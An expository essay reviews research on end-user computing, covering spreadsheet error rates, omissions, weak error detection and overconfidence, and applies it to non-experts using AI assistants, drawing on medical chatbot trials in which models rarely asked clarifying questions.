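# What research on end-user computing suggests about AI assistants used by non-experts

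## What end-user computing is and why it worried researchers

End-user computing is the building, changing or running of computer applications by people whose main job is not computing. Examples include an accountant keeping a budget in a spreadsheet and a nurse setting up a small database of ward supplies. Information-systems researchers have studied such people since the early 1980s, when a good deal of corporate computing had already moved out of the computing department. Much of their work concerns unnoticed mistakes that competent people make with ordinary tools.

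A well-known spreadsheet error occurred at Fidelity Investments, the American fund manager. In November 1994, Fidelity estimated that its Magellan fund would distribute $4.32 a share at the end of the year, but it then made no such distribution. The company's president, J. Gary Burkhead, explained why in a letter that a shareholder quoted in RISKS Digest (1995), an online forum on computer failures. A tax accountant had left out the minus sign when copying the fund's net loss from its financial records, which were correct, into a separate spreadsheet. This turned a $1.3 billion loss into a gain of the same size, putting the estimate off by $2.6 billion. The first review missed the error, which was found only when Fidelity prepared the actual distribution, a process that included a review by outside auditors.

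This is the company's own account, and The Spokesman-Review's *Corporations Turn Somersaults To Avoid Blame*, a reprinted New York Times article, included the missing minus sign in a list of corporate excuses. Still, the mechanism is easy to believe, because a gain of $1.3 billion is possible for a large fund and the spreadsheet gave no warning. A mistake that produces a plausible result and no warning is a silent error.

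The same worry now arises with AI assistants. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can write prose, formulas and computer code. An AI assistant is a product built on such a model. It answers requests in ordinary language and may use tools such as a web browser. A request, or prompt, is whatever the user types or says, together with any attached files. An assistant that takes actions itself, such as editing files or sending email, is an agent. A non-expert user is someone who uses any of these systems without technical knowledge of how they work. Such a user may still be an expert in their own field. Fidelity's accountant, for example, presumably knew more tax law than any of the company's programmers.

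### How computing left the computing department

*Defining and Adopting an End User Computing Policy* (2019), a case study from the financial firm Wesleyan, reports that before the 1980s an organisation's IT department controlled all serious computing. A business unit that wanted a new program had to wait through a long development cycle, and sometimes its needs had changed by the time the program arrived. EDP Analyzer (1981) described a company whose computing staff had already written programs for the standard reports but could not keep up with requests for new ones. The staff eventually bought FOCUS, a data management package with a simple query language. They could then prepare a procedure once and let users run it themselves, with users supplying only the details that varied.

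Tools of this kind were one of several changes that came at about the same time. Sisson, in *Managing Microcomputers and End-User Computing*, compared earlier computers to 18-wheel trucks, which nobody without special training would rent to move house. Then terminals and microcomputers became cheap, operating systems became easier to use, and new languages let people query a computer without knowing how to program. Sisson counted 8.3 million terminals and 2.4 million microcomputers in the United States against 300,000 data processing professionals, and concluded that end users outnumbered the professionals 33 to 1. The ratio is loose because he was evidently using machines as a stand-in for people. *Risks of End User Software Development*, in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, gives a later American estimate that counted people directly, with 55 million self-taught developers and 2.75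 million professional programmers in 2005, or 20 to 1.

Spreadsheets did more than any other tool to spread end-user computing. A spreadsheet formula is an instruction in one cell that computes a value from other cells. For example, =SUM(B3:B5) adds the numbers in cells B3 to B5 and updates the total whenever one of them changes. Anyone who writes such a formula has written a small program. Sisson quotes a Bank of America official who wondered how the bank's loan officers were deciding on loans "with their IBM PCs and Visicalcs". VisiCalc was an early spreadsheet program.

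End-user computing began before Microsoft Excel arrived in 1985, the event to which the Wesleyan case study dates its birth. Butler Cox Foundation's *End-User Computing* (1982) already used the term for users who play a "direct, active and creative part" in developing and operating their own systems, and who are largely responsible for their own applications and data. One of the field's founding studies looked at people who were not using spreadsheets at all.

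### Who the end users were

That study is *The Management of End User Computing* (1981), by John Rockart and Lauren Flannery of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They had begun field interviews at seven companies and reported on the first they had finished, a multi-billion-dollar maker of information processing products that they gave the false name "APEX". Employees there worked on a timesharing system, in which many people use one central computer through terminals, and wrote their programs mainly in APL, a compact language suited to numerical work. Over five years, APEX's total data processing budget had grown by 10% a year and timesharing by almost 25%. The system had more than 3,000 users, who spent tens of millions of dollars a year on it, and management felt spending was getting out of control.

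The researchers confidentially interviewed about thirty users. Each interview began as an open conversation about the person's computing and then covered any topics on the researchers' list that had not come up. The users liked the speed of APL, the chance to try a rough version before paying for a full one, and the freedom to run a job when they wanted. All of them also complained about the central department, which worked in COBOL, the standard business language of the time. One APL programmer said that users would wait at least eight months for that department to start development, and that design and programming might then take years. Departments also had a budgetary reason to do their own programming, because APEX capped the number of staff in its computing groups but let other departments hire whom they liked. Some of those departments' "financial analysts" and "market researchers"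 were in effect full-time programmers.

Most of the people Rockart and Flannery met did no programming, though the two researchers had expected to find people who wrote programs for their own use.

| Group | What its members did | Estimated share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Unsophisticated end users | Ran systems that others had built, often by choosing from menus | 70–80% |
| Sophisticated end users | Built applications for their own needs and occasionally helped others | About 10% |
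| Local functional support personnel | Built applications for colleagues in their own department | 5–10% |
| Professional support staff | Built and maintained timesharing applications as their official job | Under 5% |

These shares are rough because they are based on thirty interviews, and the figure for the largest group also draws on early data from the other companies. The revised version, *The management of end user computing* (1983), described six types of user instead of four, each needing different education, support and control.

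The local functional support personnel, whom later sections call local experts, were colleagues outside the computing department who built tools for others and helped them. According to a manager in corporate planning, people wrote their own programs when APL first arrived. Then a few in each department became good at it, and the rest gradually stopped and went to them instead. Several of these experts estimated that they spent over 80% of their time coding, yet they did not think of themselves as programmers. Most felt that documentation was not part of their job, which is one reason applications vital to APEX's operations had none.

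So a mistake by one builder could reach many people who could not read the program. AI assistants may change who builds applications. In 1981, someone in the largest group who wanted an application would have had to find a colleague who knew APL. Someone in that group can now describe the application to an assistant and get a working version. People who request these AI-built applications often never read the code.

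Even experienced users at APEX had trouble with data. A database has a schema, a plan of which tables exist, what each column holds and how the tables connect. Someone who does not know the schema may be unable to find a figure or tell what it means. APEX left users to deal with this problem themselves. A member of the support staff said that many of them typed their data in again because some files were so hard to get at. He worried that this would lead to errors, as it did at Fidelity, where a minus sign was lost when a number was retyped.

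### One person in three roles

In the title of a 1982 paper, Gordon Davis gave the best-known early warning that user-developed systems can be dangerous to an organisation. Louise Pryor's *User-developed software* quotes a version of that title and describes both the benefits and the risks. Users keep control of their system, can hope for quick changes, and don't have to explain the problem to a separate programmer. But few users know much software engineering. Their systems can grow large and hard to maintain, and often escape rigorous quality control.

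The layer of communication that Pryor is glad to lose was slow and expensive, but it also worked as a check. In a conventional project, one person states what the program should do, another builds it, and ideally a third tests it. At each handover, someone has to explain what they mean to a person who doesn't already share their assumptions, and this step disappears when one person does all three jobs.

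*Asheetoxy* (Kulesz and Wagner, 2018) includes a small spreadsheet of a traveller's hotel costs: 90 for the room, 30 for room service, 10 for electricity and 0 for water. The formula for the total leaves out the last row, water. Suppose the builder left it out because he believed that water was not a hotel cost. When he checks the formula, he will compare it with the same belief and find it correct. Testing it on the current figures won't reveal the error either, because water cost nothing on this trip and the total is 130 with or without it. The total will be wrong only on a later trip when the hotel charges for water. A colleague who asked why the formula left out the last row would have found the error in a minute.

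Builders may also be poor judges of their own work in general. *User-developed applications* (McGill, 2002) compared end users' ratings of applications they had built with independent experts' ratings. The ratings differed, suggesting that users with little experience may wrongly think their applications are good. According to UNC Charlotte's *Campus units encouraged to consider security controls for applications* (2013), people who work on data without the IT department "inherit risks once controlled by IT". They do not automatically adopt the testing routines that went with IT's control.

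Alavi and Weiss (1985), in *Managing the Risks Associated with End-User Computing*, identified the risks at each stage of an end-user application's life and proposed controls for them. Their approach has an advantage over a general warning because an application that was sound when finished can still go wrong in use. For instance, a user may type a number over a formula, and the cell will no longer recalculate.

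Sisson thought the gain outweighed the danger. His favourite example was a cost analyst at a steel company who had previously worked in sales. The analyst knew that the company reported profits only by product line, and that a single line made up 60% of its business. Given a terminal and the invoice data, he worked out within days which individual products made money, which explained swings in profit that had puzzled everyone. A programmer would probably not have known to ask the question. Sisson warned that a powerful tool lets people make "powerful mistakes, inadvertently or fraudulently", but he concluded that keeping such tools from people would do far more harm than a few bad decisions. He conceded that he had seen no formal study of whether decisions improved, and his judgement rested largely on a belief in the value of individual initiative.

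### Error, unintended misuse and abuse

Those last two adverbs describe different things, and there is a third case between them. An honest error is a failure to do what one meant to do, or a sound attempt based on a misunderstanding. Unintended misuse is using a system in a way that causes harm or exceeds its limits, without intending harm. Deliberate abuse, in the ordinary sense, requires that intent.

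Research on automation offers an example of unintended misuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe how the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The crew did not intend this, and nobody need have pressed a wrong button; they relied on a system that was no longer reliable. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper established much of the vocabulary, define misuse as this kind of overreliance. They use "abuse", without implying malice, to mean that designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result.

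Spreadsheet researchers use different categories. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, borrowed a distinction from the study of car accidents between errors, which are inevitable and carry no blame, and violations, such as speeding, which are blameworthy even when no accident follows. In spreadsheet work, a violation would normally be a breach of the organisation's development policy or of outside regulations, and Panko's examples also include fraud. The category is therefore wider than abuse, since an analyst who skips a compulsory review to meet a deadline commits a violation but may mean no harm.

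All these distinctions depend on what the user was thinking, which is rarely clear from a finished file. In Kulesz and Wagner's hotel bill, the user may have clicked on the wrong cell, thought that water did not count, or left it out on purpose to lower a refund and made the omission look like a slip. All three produce the same formula, so Kulesz and Wagner classify only what is wrong with the spreadsheet, regardless of motive.

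Where investigators or reporters have established a cause, ordinary mistakes are far more common than attacks. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet disasters from 1995 to 2026, including Fidelity's. Formula errors, data-entry slips and data-handling mistakes account for 71, deliberate manipulation for 6, and the use of a spreadsheet as a means of attack for 1. The true gap may be smaller, because the collection contains only failures that became public, and successful frauds stay hidden. Manipulation can also be costly even though few cases are known. In one of the six, John Rusnak, a trader at Allfirst, hid $691 million of losses for four years, partly by manipulating spreadsheet data.

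Designers who plan mainly for attackers can still overlook most of this. They usually start by working out what an attacker wants, then try to block it. The organisations Sisson had worked with used passwords and otherwise relied mostly on having trustworthy staff. But Fidelity's accountant was, as far as anyone knows, trustworthy, and was allowed to open the spreadsheet. AI assistants can have the same weakness. A safeguard that blocks requests for malicious software responds to signs of bad intent, and a polite request from an analyst who has attached last year's figures by mistake contains none.

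## Mistakes users make in formulas and in requests

The lost minus sign at Fidelity was an ordinary slip, and people make such slips at a fairly steady rate. Researchers who study human error call the long-run average number of mistakes per hundred actions of one kind a base error rate. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts this rate at 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial mental work, such as calculating or writing a program statement. Spreadsheet work falls within that range. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets for various tasks, and on average 3.9% of their cells were wrong, a share researchers call the cell error rate.

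Professional programmers do only a little better. In the four large sets of industry records Panko uses for comparison, which cover about 10,000 code inspections, average error rates ranged from 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. The comparison is rough because a line of code and a spreadsheet cell take different amounts of work, but it suggests that the errors probably aren't due mainly to users being amateurs. Practice also helps only to a limited extent. In the studies Panko cites, inexperienced people make about twice as many errors as experienced ones, and the rate barely falls after the first six months.

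### How small error rates add up

At a cell error rate of 3.9%, more than 96 cells in every 100 are right. The trouble is that the figure at the bottom of a spreadsheet usually depends on many other cells. Suppose it depends on *n* cells, and each has a probability *e* of being wrong. The probability that any one cell is right is 1 − *e*. If errors occur independently, the probability that all of them are right is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which gives

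P(wrong final result) = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of *e* = 0.039 per cell and *n* = 25 cells, the chance that every cell is right is 0.961^25, or about 37%. The chance of a wrong result is therefore about 63%.

| Cell error rate | 25 dependent cells | 100 dependent cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |

The risk is 63% in both cases because it depends mostly on *e* multiplied by *n*, which is close to 1 in each. To keep the risk at 5% with 100 dependent cells, a builder could get no more than about one cell in 2,000 wrong, a rate about 75 times lower than the laboratory average.

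A hundred cells is not many for a company spreadsheet. Panko cites a study of 9,120 spreadsheets from Enron, the failed energy company, which held over 20 million formula cells, an average of more than 2,200 each. Most of those were probably copies of a formula in a neighbouring cell, so *n* should mainly count formulas written separately. But copying can also introduce errors, particularly when the formula has to change from one cell to the next.

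The independence assumption is convenient but not quite true. Someone who misunderstands depreciation will get it wrong in every formula that uses it, and some builders are more careful than others. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, describe an audit of three workbooks from one industrial firm, with cell error rates of 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7%. For a result that depends on 25 cells, those rates imply error risks of about 2%, 28% and 82%, which average 37%. Putting the average of the three rates into the formula gives 49% instead. So when errors cluster, more spreadsheets are error-free than the formula suggests.

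The formula also assumes that any wrong cell makes the final result wrong. But two errors can cancel out, and an error may not affect the current figures, as with the hotel bill that left out a water charge of zero. So the formula is a good guide to how fast risk grows with size, though it probably overstates the risk for any particular spreadsheet.

### How far to trust the averages

Audits of spreadsheets in actual use seem to confirm the formula. Panko gathered results for 85 spreadsheets, most inspected by commercial auditing firms, with several days spent on each. The auditors found errors in 94% of them.

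Powell and colleagues had already criticised an earlier version of this collection, which covered 88 spreadsheets and gave the same 94%, along with an average cell error rate of 5.2%. Three of its seven sources were unpublished, and most included little detail on what counted as an error. One consulting firm's reviews of 30 financial models supplied 70% of the spreadsheets behind the 5.2%. The firm had reported that its auditors raised an "issue" with the developer about 6.9% of formulas. The auditors were reviewing first versions of the models, which then went through an average of six revisions.

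Panko had left out older audits because he thought methods had improved after 1995. Those audits tend to give lower error rates. In one, a single auditor spent about two hours on each of 20 spreadsheets and found errors in five. An audit that short will miss many errors, so the result reflects the auditing as much as the spreadsheets. The British tax authority's figure is harder to dismiss because the authority counted only errors that meant more tax was due. It found such errors in 10.7% of 273 small-business returns.

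Powell and colleagues were wary of the laboratory figures as well. In the laboratory, one person quickly builds a small spreadsheet and hardly uses it afterwards, whereas in a company, a team often spends months building a spreadsheet that people use repeatedly. These differences could bias the results either way, because a bigger spreadsheet has more places for an error but repeated use gives people more chances to notice one. Working with others may matter too. In one experiment, people working alone had a cell error rate of 4.6%, compared with 1.0% for groups of three doing the same task.

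The three reviewers concluded that nobody could give managers a reliable figure for how common spreadsheet errors are. Their own audits suggested that errors were not negligible, and they knew of no study of actual spreadsheets that had found them to be rare or inconsequential. But the audits also found many cells where careful researchers could disagree about whether there was an error.

How much the errors matter is a separate question, which Powell and colleagues call the least studied of all. Quantitative errors make a number wrong now, while qualitative errors are risky habits that may make a number wrong later. Typing a tax rate directly into a formula is a qualitative error because the result is correct until the rate changes. In the industrial firm's three workbooks, the auditors found 1,832 faulty cells out of 60,446, about 3%, but only 241 of them, or 0.4% of all cells, had quantitative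 errors. Counting only quantitative errors lowers the estimated risk for a result that depends on 100 cells from 95% to about 33%. The auditors saw no wrong value large enough to have done the company severe harm.

Other evidence on impact is mostly anecdotal. Errors threw off the results of two audited spreadsheets by 1.2% and 16%. Professional auditors told Panko that roughly 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors. That estimate is compatible with the 94% figure, because most spreadsheets can contain a mistake while few contain one that would lose somebody money.

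### Mechanical, logic and omission errors

Panko and Halverson sorted quantitative errors by how people make them. A mechanical error is a slip, such as mistyping or clicking the wrong cell. A logic error is a wrong formula that the builder believes is right, because they got the mathematics wrong or misunderstood the subject. An omission error leaves out something the calculation needs.

Two experiments measured the share of errors of each type. The experimenters knew the correct answer and the instructions people had received, so they could classify errors more confidently than an auditor who has only the finished file.

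| Type | Panko and Halverson's experiment | Panko and Sprague's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 45% | 44% |
| Mechanical | 23% | 3% |
| Omission | 31% | 53% |

Logic errors made up a little under half of the total both times, but the shares of the other two error types changed a great deal. Panko traces the high number of omissions in the second experiment to the wording of the task. Participants had to work out the cost of building a wall, and read in two short sentences that a crew of two would work for three eight-hour days, so the labour comes to 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours. Almost everyone who made an omission error left out one of those three numbers. Someone who forgot the size of the crew would get 24 hours, which is a plausible time for building a wall. Panko attributes these omissions to overloaded memory, with participants reading and understanding the missing number but losing track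 of it while they built the formula.

The share of omissions depends partly on how many facts a person has to hold in mind at once, how the source presents them, and whether researchers look for omissions at all. In an early experiment, Brown and Gould found errors in 44% of the spreadsheets without counting omissions, and in 63% when they counted them.

Omissions are the hardest of the three to see because they leave nothing wrong on the screen. A checker can compare a mistyped number with the original, and a reader who understands a faulty formula can object to it. But a formula that multiplies three days by eight hours is correct in what it includes, so to find the mistake a checker has to go back to the facts of the job and ask what else should be in the formula. The builder may have left something out because he misread the situation, as with the hotel bill, and Panko says people rarely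 detect such omissions.

He bases that on research into human error generally. The spreadsheet evidence shows the same pattern, but less strongly. Powell and colleagues describe an experiment by Teo and Tan in which people built a spreadsheet and later returned to it to try different assumptions. The second time, they corrected 39% of their earlier mechanical errors and 30% of their logic and omission errors.

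### The same mistakes in a request

All three types of error also occur in requests to an AI assistant. An analyst who attaches last year's figures has made a mechanical error. If she asks for the plain average of profit margins across branches of very different sizes, she has made a logic error, because that average will not be the company's margin. If she forgets to mention that one branch closed in June, she has made an omission error. In each case the assistant may reply fluently to the request as written, so her mistake becomes a silent error, just as it would in a spreadsheet.

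Non-expert users do send requests like these. For *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 real conversations in which people asked chatbots about health. They found messages without the necessary context, and leading questions that invited the model to agree with a mistaken idea.

The reasoning behind the accumulation formula also applies to requests. If a good answer depends on five facts and a user mentions each of them 90% of the time, 41% of requests will lack at least one. The 90% is invented, and independence is an even worse assumption here than it was for cells. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues that omissions from requests are not random, because people leave out what seems obvious to them. Someone who doesn't realise that her diabetes is related to her vomiting will probably leave out the diabetes,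 the insulin and the skipped dose together.

The people costing a wall had every number they needed but left one out of the formula. By contrast, someone writing a request about an illness, a legal dispute or a broken boiler often can't tell which facts to include, and knowing that is a large part of an expert's job. Doctors deal with this problem by asking questions. In a study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's history alone matched the final one in 66 cases.

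### A trial with 1,298 people

A randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), is the most direct test of what happens when ordinary people supply the facts. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. The University of Oxford, where the trial was run, gives as examples a young man with a severe headache after a night out with friends and a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. The 1,298 participants, all in the United Kingdom, had to say what condition might explain the symptoms and what the person should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

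The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source. Most of the control group used a search engine. According to *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), which reused the data, the trial produced 1,800 conversations with the models. If the four groups were of similar size, each person who used a model worked through about two scenarios.

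The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no person in between.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure, and they seem to have done worse at identifying the condition. Science News reports in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that people who used search tools identified it correctly more than 40% of the time, compared with about 35% for chatbot users, a statistically meaningful difference.

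The participants were relaying a written scenario rather than describing their own illness. Their task was easier than a real patient's because the scenario contained the relevant facts, but harder because they couldn't answer follow-up questions about anything it left out.

### Where the answers were lost

Leaving things out of requests can explain only part of the fall from 94.9% to 34.5%. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that the models named at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of their conversations with participants. The rate therefore fell by 22 to 30 percentage points between the scenario and the model's replies. It fell by at least another 30 points after that, when participants had a correct condition on their screens but didn't include it in their answers.

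Missing information is an example of the first of these losses. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and, according to Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. Adam Mahdi, who leads the laboratory that ran the study, told Science News that people tend to give the facts a few at a time instead of all at once.

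But the models also contributed to the loss. They sometimes gave misleading or wrong information, and partial or irrelevant details could make their answers worse. Thirty conversations out of 1,800 are too few to show how much of the loss began with the user and how much with the model, and in some cases the two can't be separated. For example, two participants had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a dangerous bleed around the brain). Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said the person had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room.

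Mahdi said that nobody knows why such a small change had such a large effect. But the second message left out that the headache came on suddenly, and the participant would have had no particular reason to think the timing mattered. A doctor who heard about a terrible headache and a stiff neck would have asked how it started. GPT-4o could have caught the user's mistake by asking the same question, but it gave its advice without doing so.

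Users and the model also share responsibility for the second loss. Participants sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis, but according to the University of Oxford's account, the replies often mixed good recommendations with poor ones, and users struggled to tell them apart. A reply that lists several possible conditions counts as a success for the model if one of them is correct, but the user still has to pick the right one, which is the hardest step and the one they are least able to do.

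The models' own limits matter more for the course of action. Even when given the full scenario, the three models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, so better-written requests would not have raised their accuracy much beyond that.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The models in the trial were state of the art in late 2024 and are now well out of date. No one seems to have published a repeat with current models. Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a larger Chinese trial that may eventually help. The trial compared people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine. The registry entry reproduced in AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* shows that it enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its results do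 not appear to be out. For now, the evidence on newer models is fragmentary.

With current models, an untidy message does little harm as long as it contains the facts. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, had 60 medical cases rewritten as a patient might put them, without adding or removing any facts. Six models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 families judged how urgent each case was, scoring 81.8% on the original structured versions and 78.7% on the patient-style versions. Some of that small drop may come from the scoring, because a free-text answer is harder to fit to a four-point scale than a single letter.

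Several 2026 studies found that models mostly guess when facts are missing instead of asking for them. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two people read 100 deliberately vague requests and judged whether each needed a clarifying question. Both judged one necessary at least 96% of the time for one kind of vague request and every time for the other. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model of moderate size, asked a question in about 2% of cases when it had not been told to.

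Using a larger model or giving it tools does not seem to solve this problem. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested research agents that search for sources and write up an answer, including GPT-5.4 with tools. Every agent most often answered with no sign of having recognised that key information was missing. When an agent did recognise the gap, it usually stated an assumption and carried on. GPT-5.4 did this more often than most, but stating an assumption did not guarantee a better answer.

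Instructions to the model help, up to a point. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical triage, the right response to some messages is to ask for more information. Extra prompting raised the share of models' requests for information that were justified from 33.7% to 71.7%, but even then the models recognised only 33.5% of the cases where they should have asked.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, focused on the first reply. They wrote four cases that open with a short, misspelled and reassuring message and become alarming later. One begins with vomiting that the patient blames on food poisoning. Later messages show that the patient has diabetes, has skipped insulin and is breathing strangely, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. The opening message therefore combines an omission with a logic error, since it also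 gives the model a wrong explanation.

In July 2026 the researchers ran the cases on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 runs, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A patient who felt too ill to read to the end might have acted on that advice. The exception was a case that opened with "chest hurt", where all three models began with warning signs and questions. The models seem to have been more cautious when the message already sounded dangerous than when the user had not mentioned the danger.

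A short general instruction to ask first and advise later reduced the 9 runs to 0, but it didn't ensure that the models asked the right questions. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. The runs used scripted patients and covered only four cases, so the counts show that the behaviour occurs and can change, but they are weak evidence of how often real users encounter it.

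A much larger study with real users suggests that assistants give more accurate answers when they question the user. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, recruited people with symptoms through the Fitbit health app and randomly assigned 13,917 of them to five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four asked the user questions, either from a standard medical list or chosen by the model. Clinicians scored the assistant's answers for 517 people who had reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and the questioning versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the standard medical questions (77.5%) and the model's own (72.1%).

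These figures need some care because the user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an old model by 2026, and the diagnoses were self-reported. More importantly, the study counted an answer as accurate if the correct diagnosis was among the first five on the assistant's list. It is therefore evidence about the first of the two losses in Bean and colleagues' trial, the one between the facts and the model's reply, but it did not test whether people then picked the right item from the list.

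The limited evidence on the second loss suggests that it also occurs outside medicine. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models outperformed novices without it, a better result than Bean and colleagues' participants achieved. But on many of the tests, the novices with access still scored below the models working alone. One possible explanation given in the study is that novices sometimes rely too little on a model that knows more than they do.

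Everyday use is harder to measure because nobody has an answer key. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 college students to report on their conversations with ChatGPT over two weeks, and 23.1% of the reported conversations did not achieve what the student wanted. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one. The length of the conversations may not have caused the failures, since students chose which conversations to report and harder tasks take more exchanges. But further exchanges evidently did not always repair a request that had started badly.

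## Why users do not notice wrong results

Errors in formulas and requests would do little harm if people caught them afterwards. Most people do check their work, but they find only some of the errors. The detection rate is the share of errors that a person finds when checking. Researchers usually measure it by planting known errors in a spreadsheet and asking people to look for them.

In nine spreadsheet inspection experiments that Panko gathered, more than 1,000 participants found 60% of the errors on average. People get about 96% of cells right when they build a spreadsheet, so they are much worse at finding mistakes than at avoiding them. Spreadsheets are not unusually hard to check. Proofreaders catch 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones, and a software inspector working alone catches 20% to 40% of the errors in code.

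Detection rates vary widely around the 60% average. In an experiment by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers searched for 14 planted errors of varying difficulty. Three errors had detection rates below 10%, and half had rates below 40%. Fewer than 60% of participants caught even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14. More experience would probably not have helped much. Galletta and colleagues found that people with more spreadsheet experience finished checking sooner but caught no more errors.

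Detection rates in everyday work could be higher or lower than in these studies. Someone checking her own department's budget knows the subject better than a volunteer looking at an unfamiliar spreadsheet. But the volunteers were told to look for errors, and she may only be glancing over the figures before a meeting.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose a spreadsheet contains ten errors. A checker with a 60% detection rate finds six and leaves four. If a second, equally good checker had a 60% chance of finding each of those four, 1.6 would remain on average. In practice more remain, because the errors the first checker missed are mostly hard to find, and the second checker is likely to miss them too.

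Suppose five of the errors are easy to find and five are hard, and the average detection rate is still 60%.

| | Chance that one checker finds each | Left after one checker | Left after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 easy errors | 90% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 5 hard errors | 30% | 3.5 | 2.45 |
| All 10 | 60% on average | 4 | 2.5 |

The second checker now removes 1.5 errors instead of 2.4. In general, if *p* is the chance of finding an error and varies from one error to another, two checkers miss on average

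(1 − mean of *p*)² + variance of *p*

of the errors. Here that is 0.16 + 0.09, or 25%. The first term is what independence predicts, and the second is the penalty for errors differing in difficulty.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students looked for eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. Three independent checkers would find about 95% (1 − 0.37³), so the groups missed more than three times as many errors as independence predicts. Some of that shortfall may come from the meetings, since a group can talk a member out of a correct finding. The groups improved most on the hardest errors. This fits the example above, where a second checker raises detection from 30% to 51% for hard errors but only from 90% to 99% for easy ones. Most of the remaining errors are still hard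 ones.

Shared beliefs make wrong results harder to notice. If two colleagues both think that water is not a hotel cost, the second will approve a total that leaves it out as readily as the first did.

### Why people feel sure of their work

People miss four errors in ten, and they also tend to be overconfident that their work is correct. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008), 80 business-school students built a two-year income statement and then estimated the probability that they had made an error. Students working alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. Groups of three estimated 13%, and 27% of the groups had made an error. The groups were better calibrated mainly because they made fewer errors, since they were about as confident as the individuals.

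Seeing these results did not fully convince the students. When the experimenter asked those in one class who had worked alone to raise their hands if they had got the task right, well over half did. Experienced people make the same misjudgement. Brown and Gould had nine highly experienced developers build three spreadsheets each. All nine made at least one error, yet their average rating of their own accuracy was "quite confident".

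Panko's explanation is that people remember the errors they catch but have no memory of the ones they miss. Someone who makes ten errors and fixes six remembers six successful checks and no failures, just as he would if he had made only six errors. Finding errors can therefore make him more confident in a spreadsheet that still contains several. Similarly, a study of ships' officers found that they repeatedly steered too close to other vessels and became more confident in their skill each time they avoided a collision.

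Detailed feedback can correct this. Expert bridge players, who see and analyse the result of every hand, judge their own accuracy well. Blackjack dealers also see thousands of hands but have no reason to analyse them, and they judge their accuracy at blackjack no better than anyone else does. Most spreadsheet builders are closer to the dealers, since they seldom learn which of their old spreadsheets were wrong.

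*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which merely seeing a spreadsheet produce values made people more confident in it, even though nothing indicated whether the values were right. Users were also far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. A wrong formula is easier to miss when it produces an ordinary-looking number, such as 48,210.55, than when it produces an error message.

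An assistant's reply can look finished too, and it usually includes reasons to believe it. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. The evaluators tended to treat fluent writing, clear structure and plausible citations as signs that an answer was correct, and did so more as the tasks became denser. The review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI expressed, an effect that lasted after the AI was gone.

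### Following a wrong answer

Panko explains spreadsheet errors using a well-known puzzle in which a wrong answer can feel right. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents. The correct answer is five cents. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

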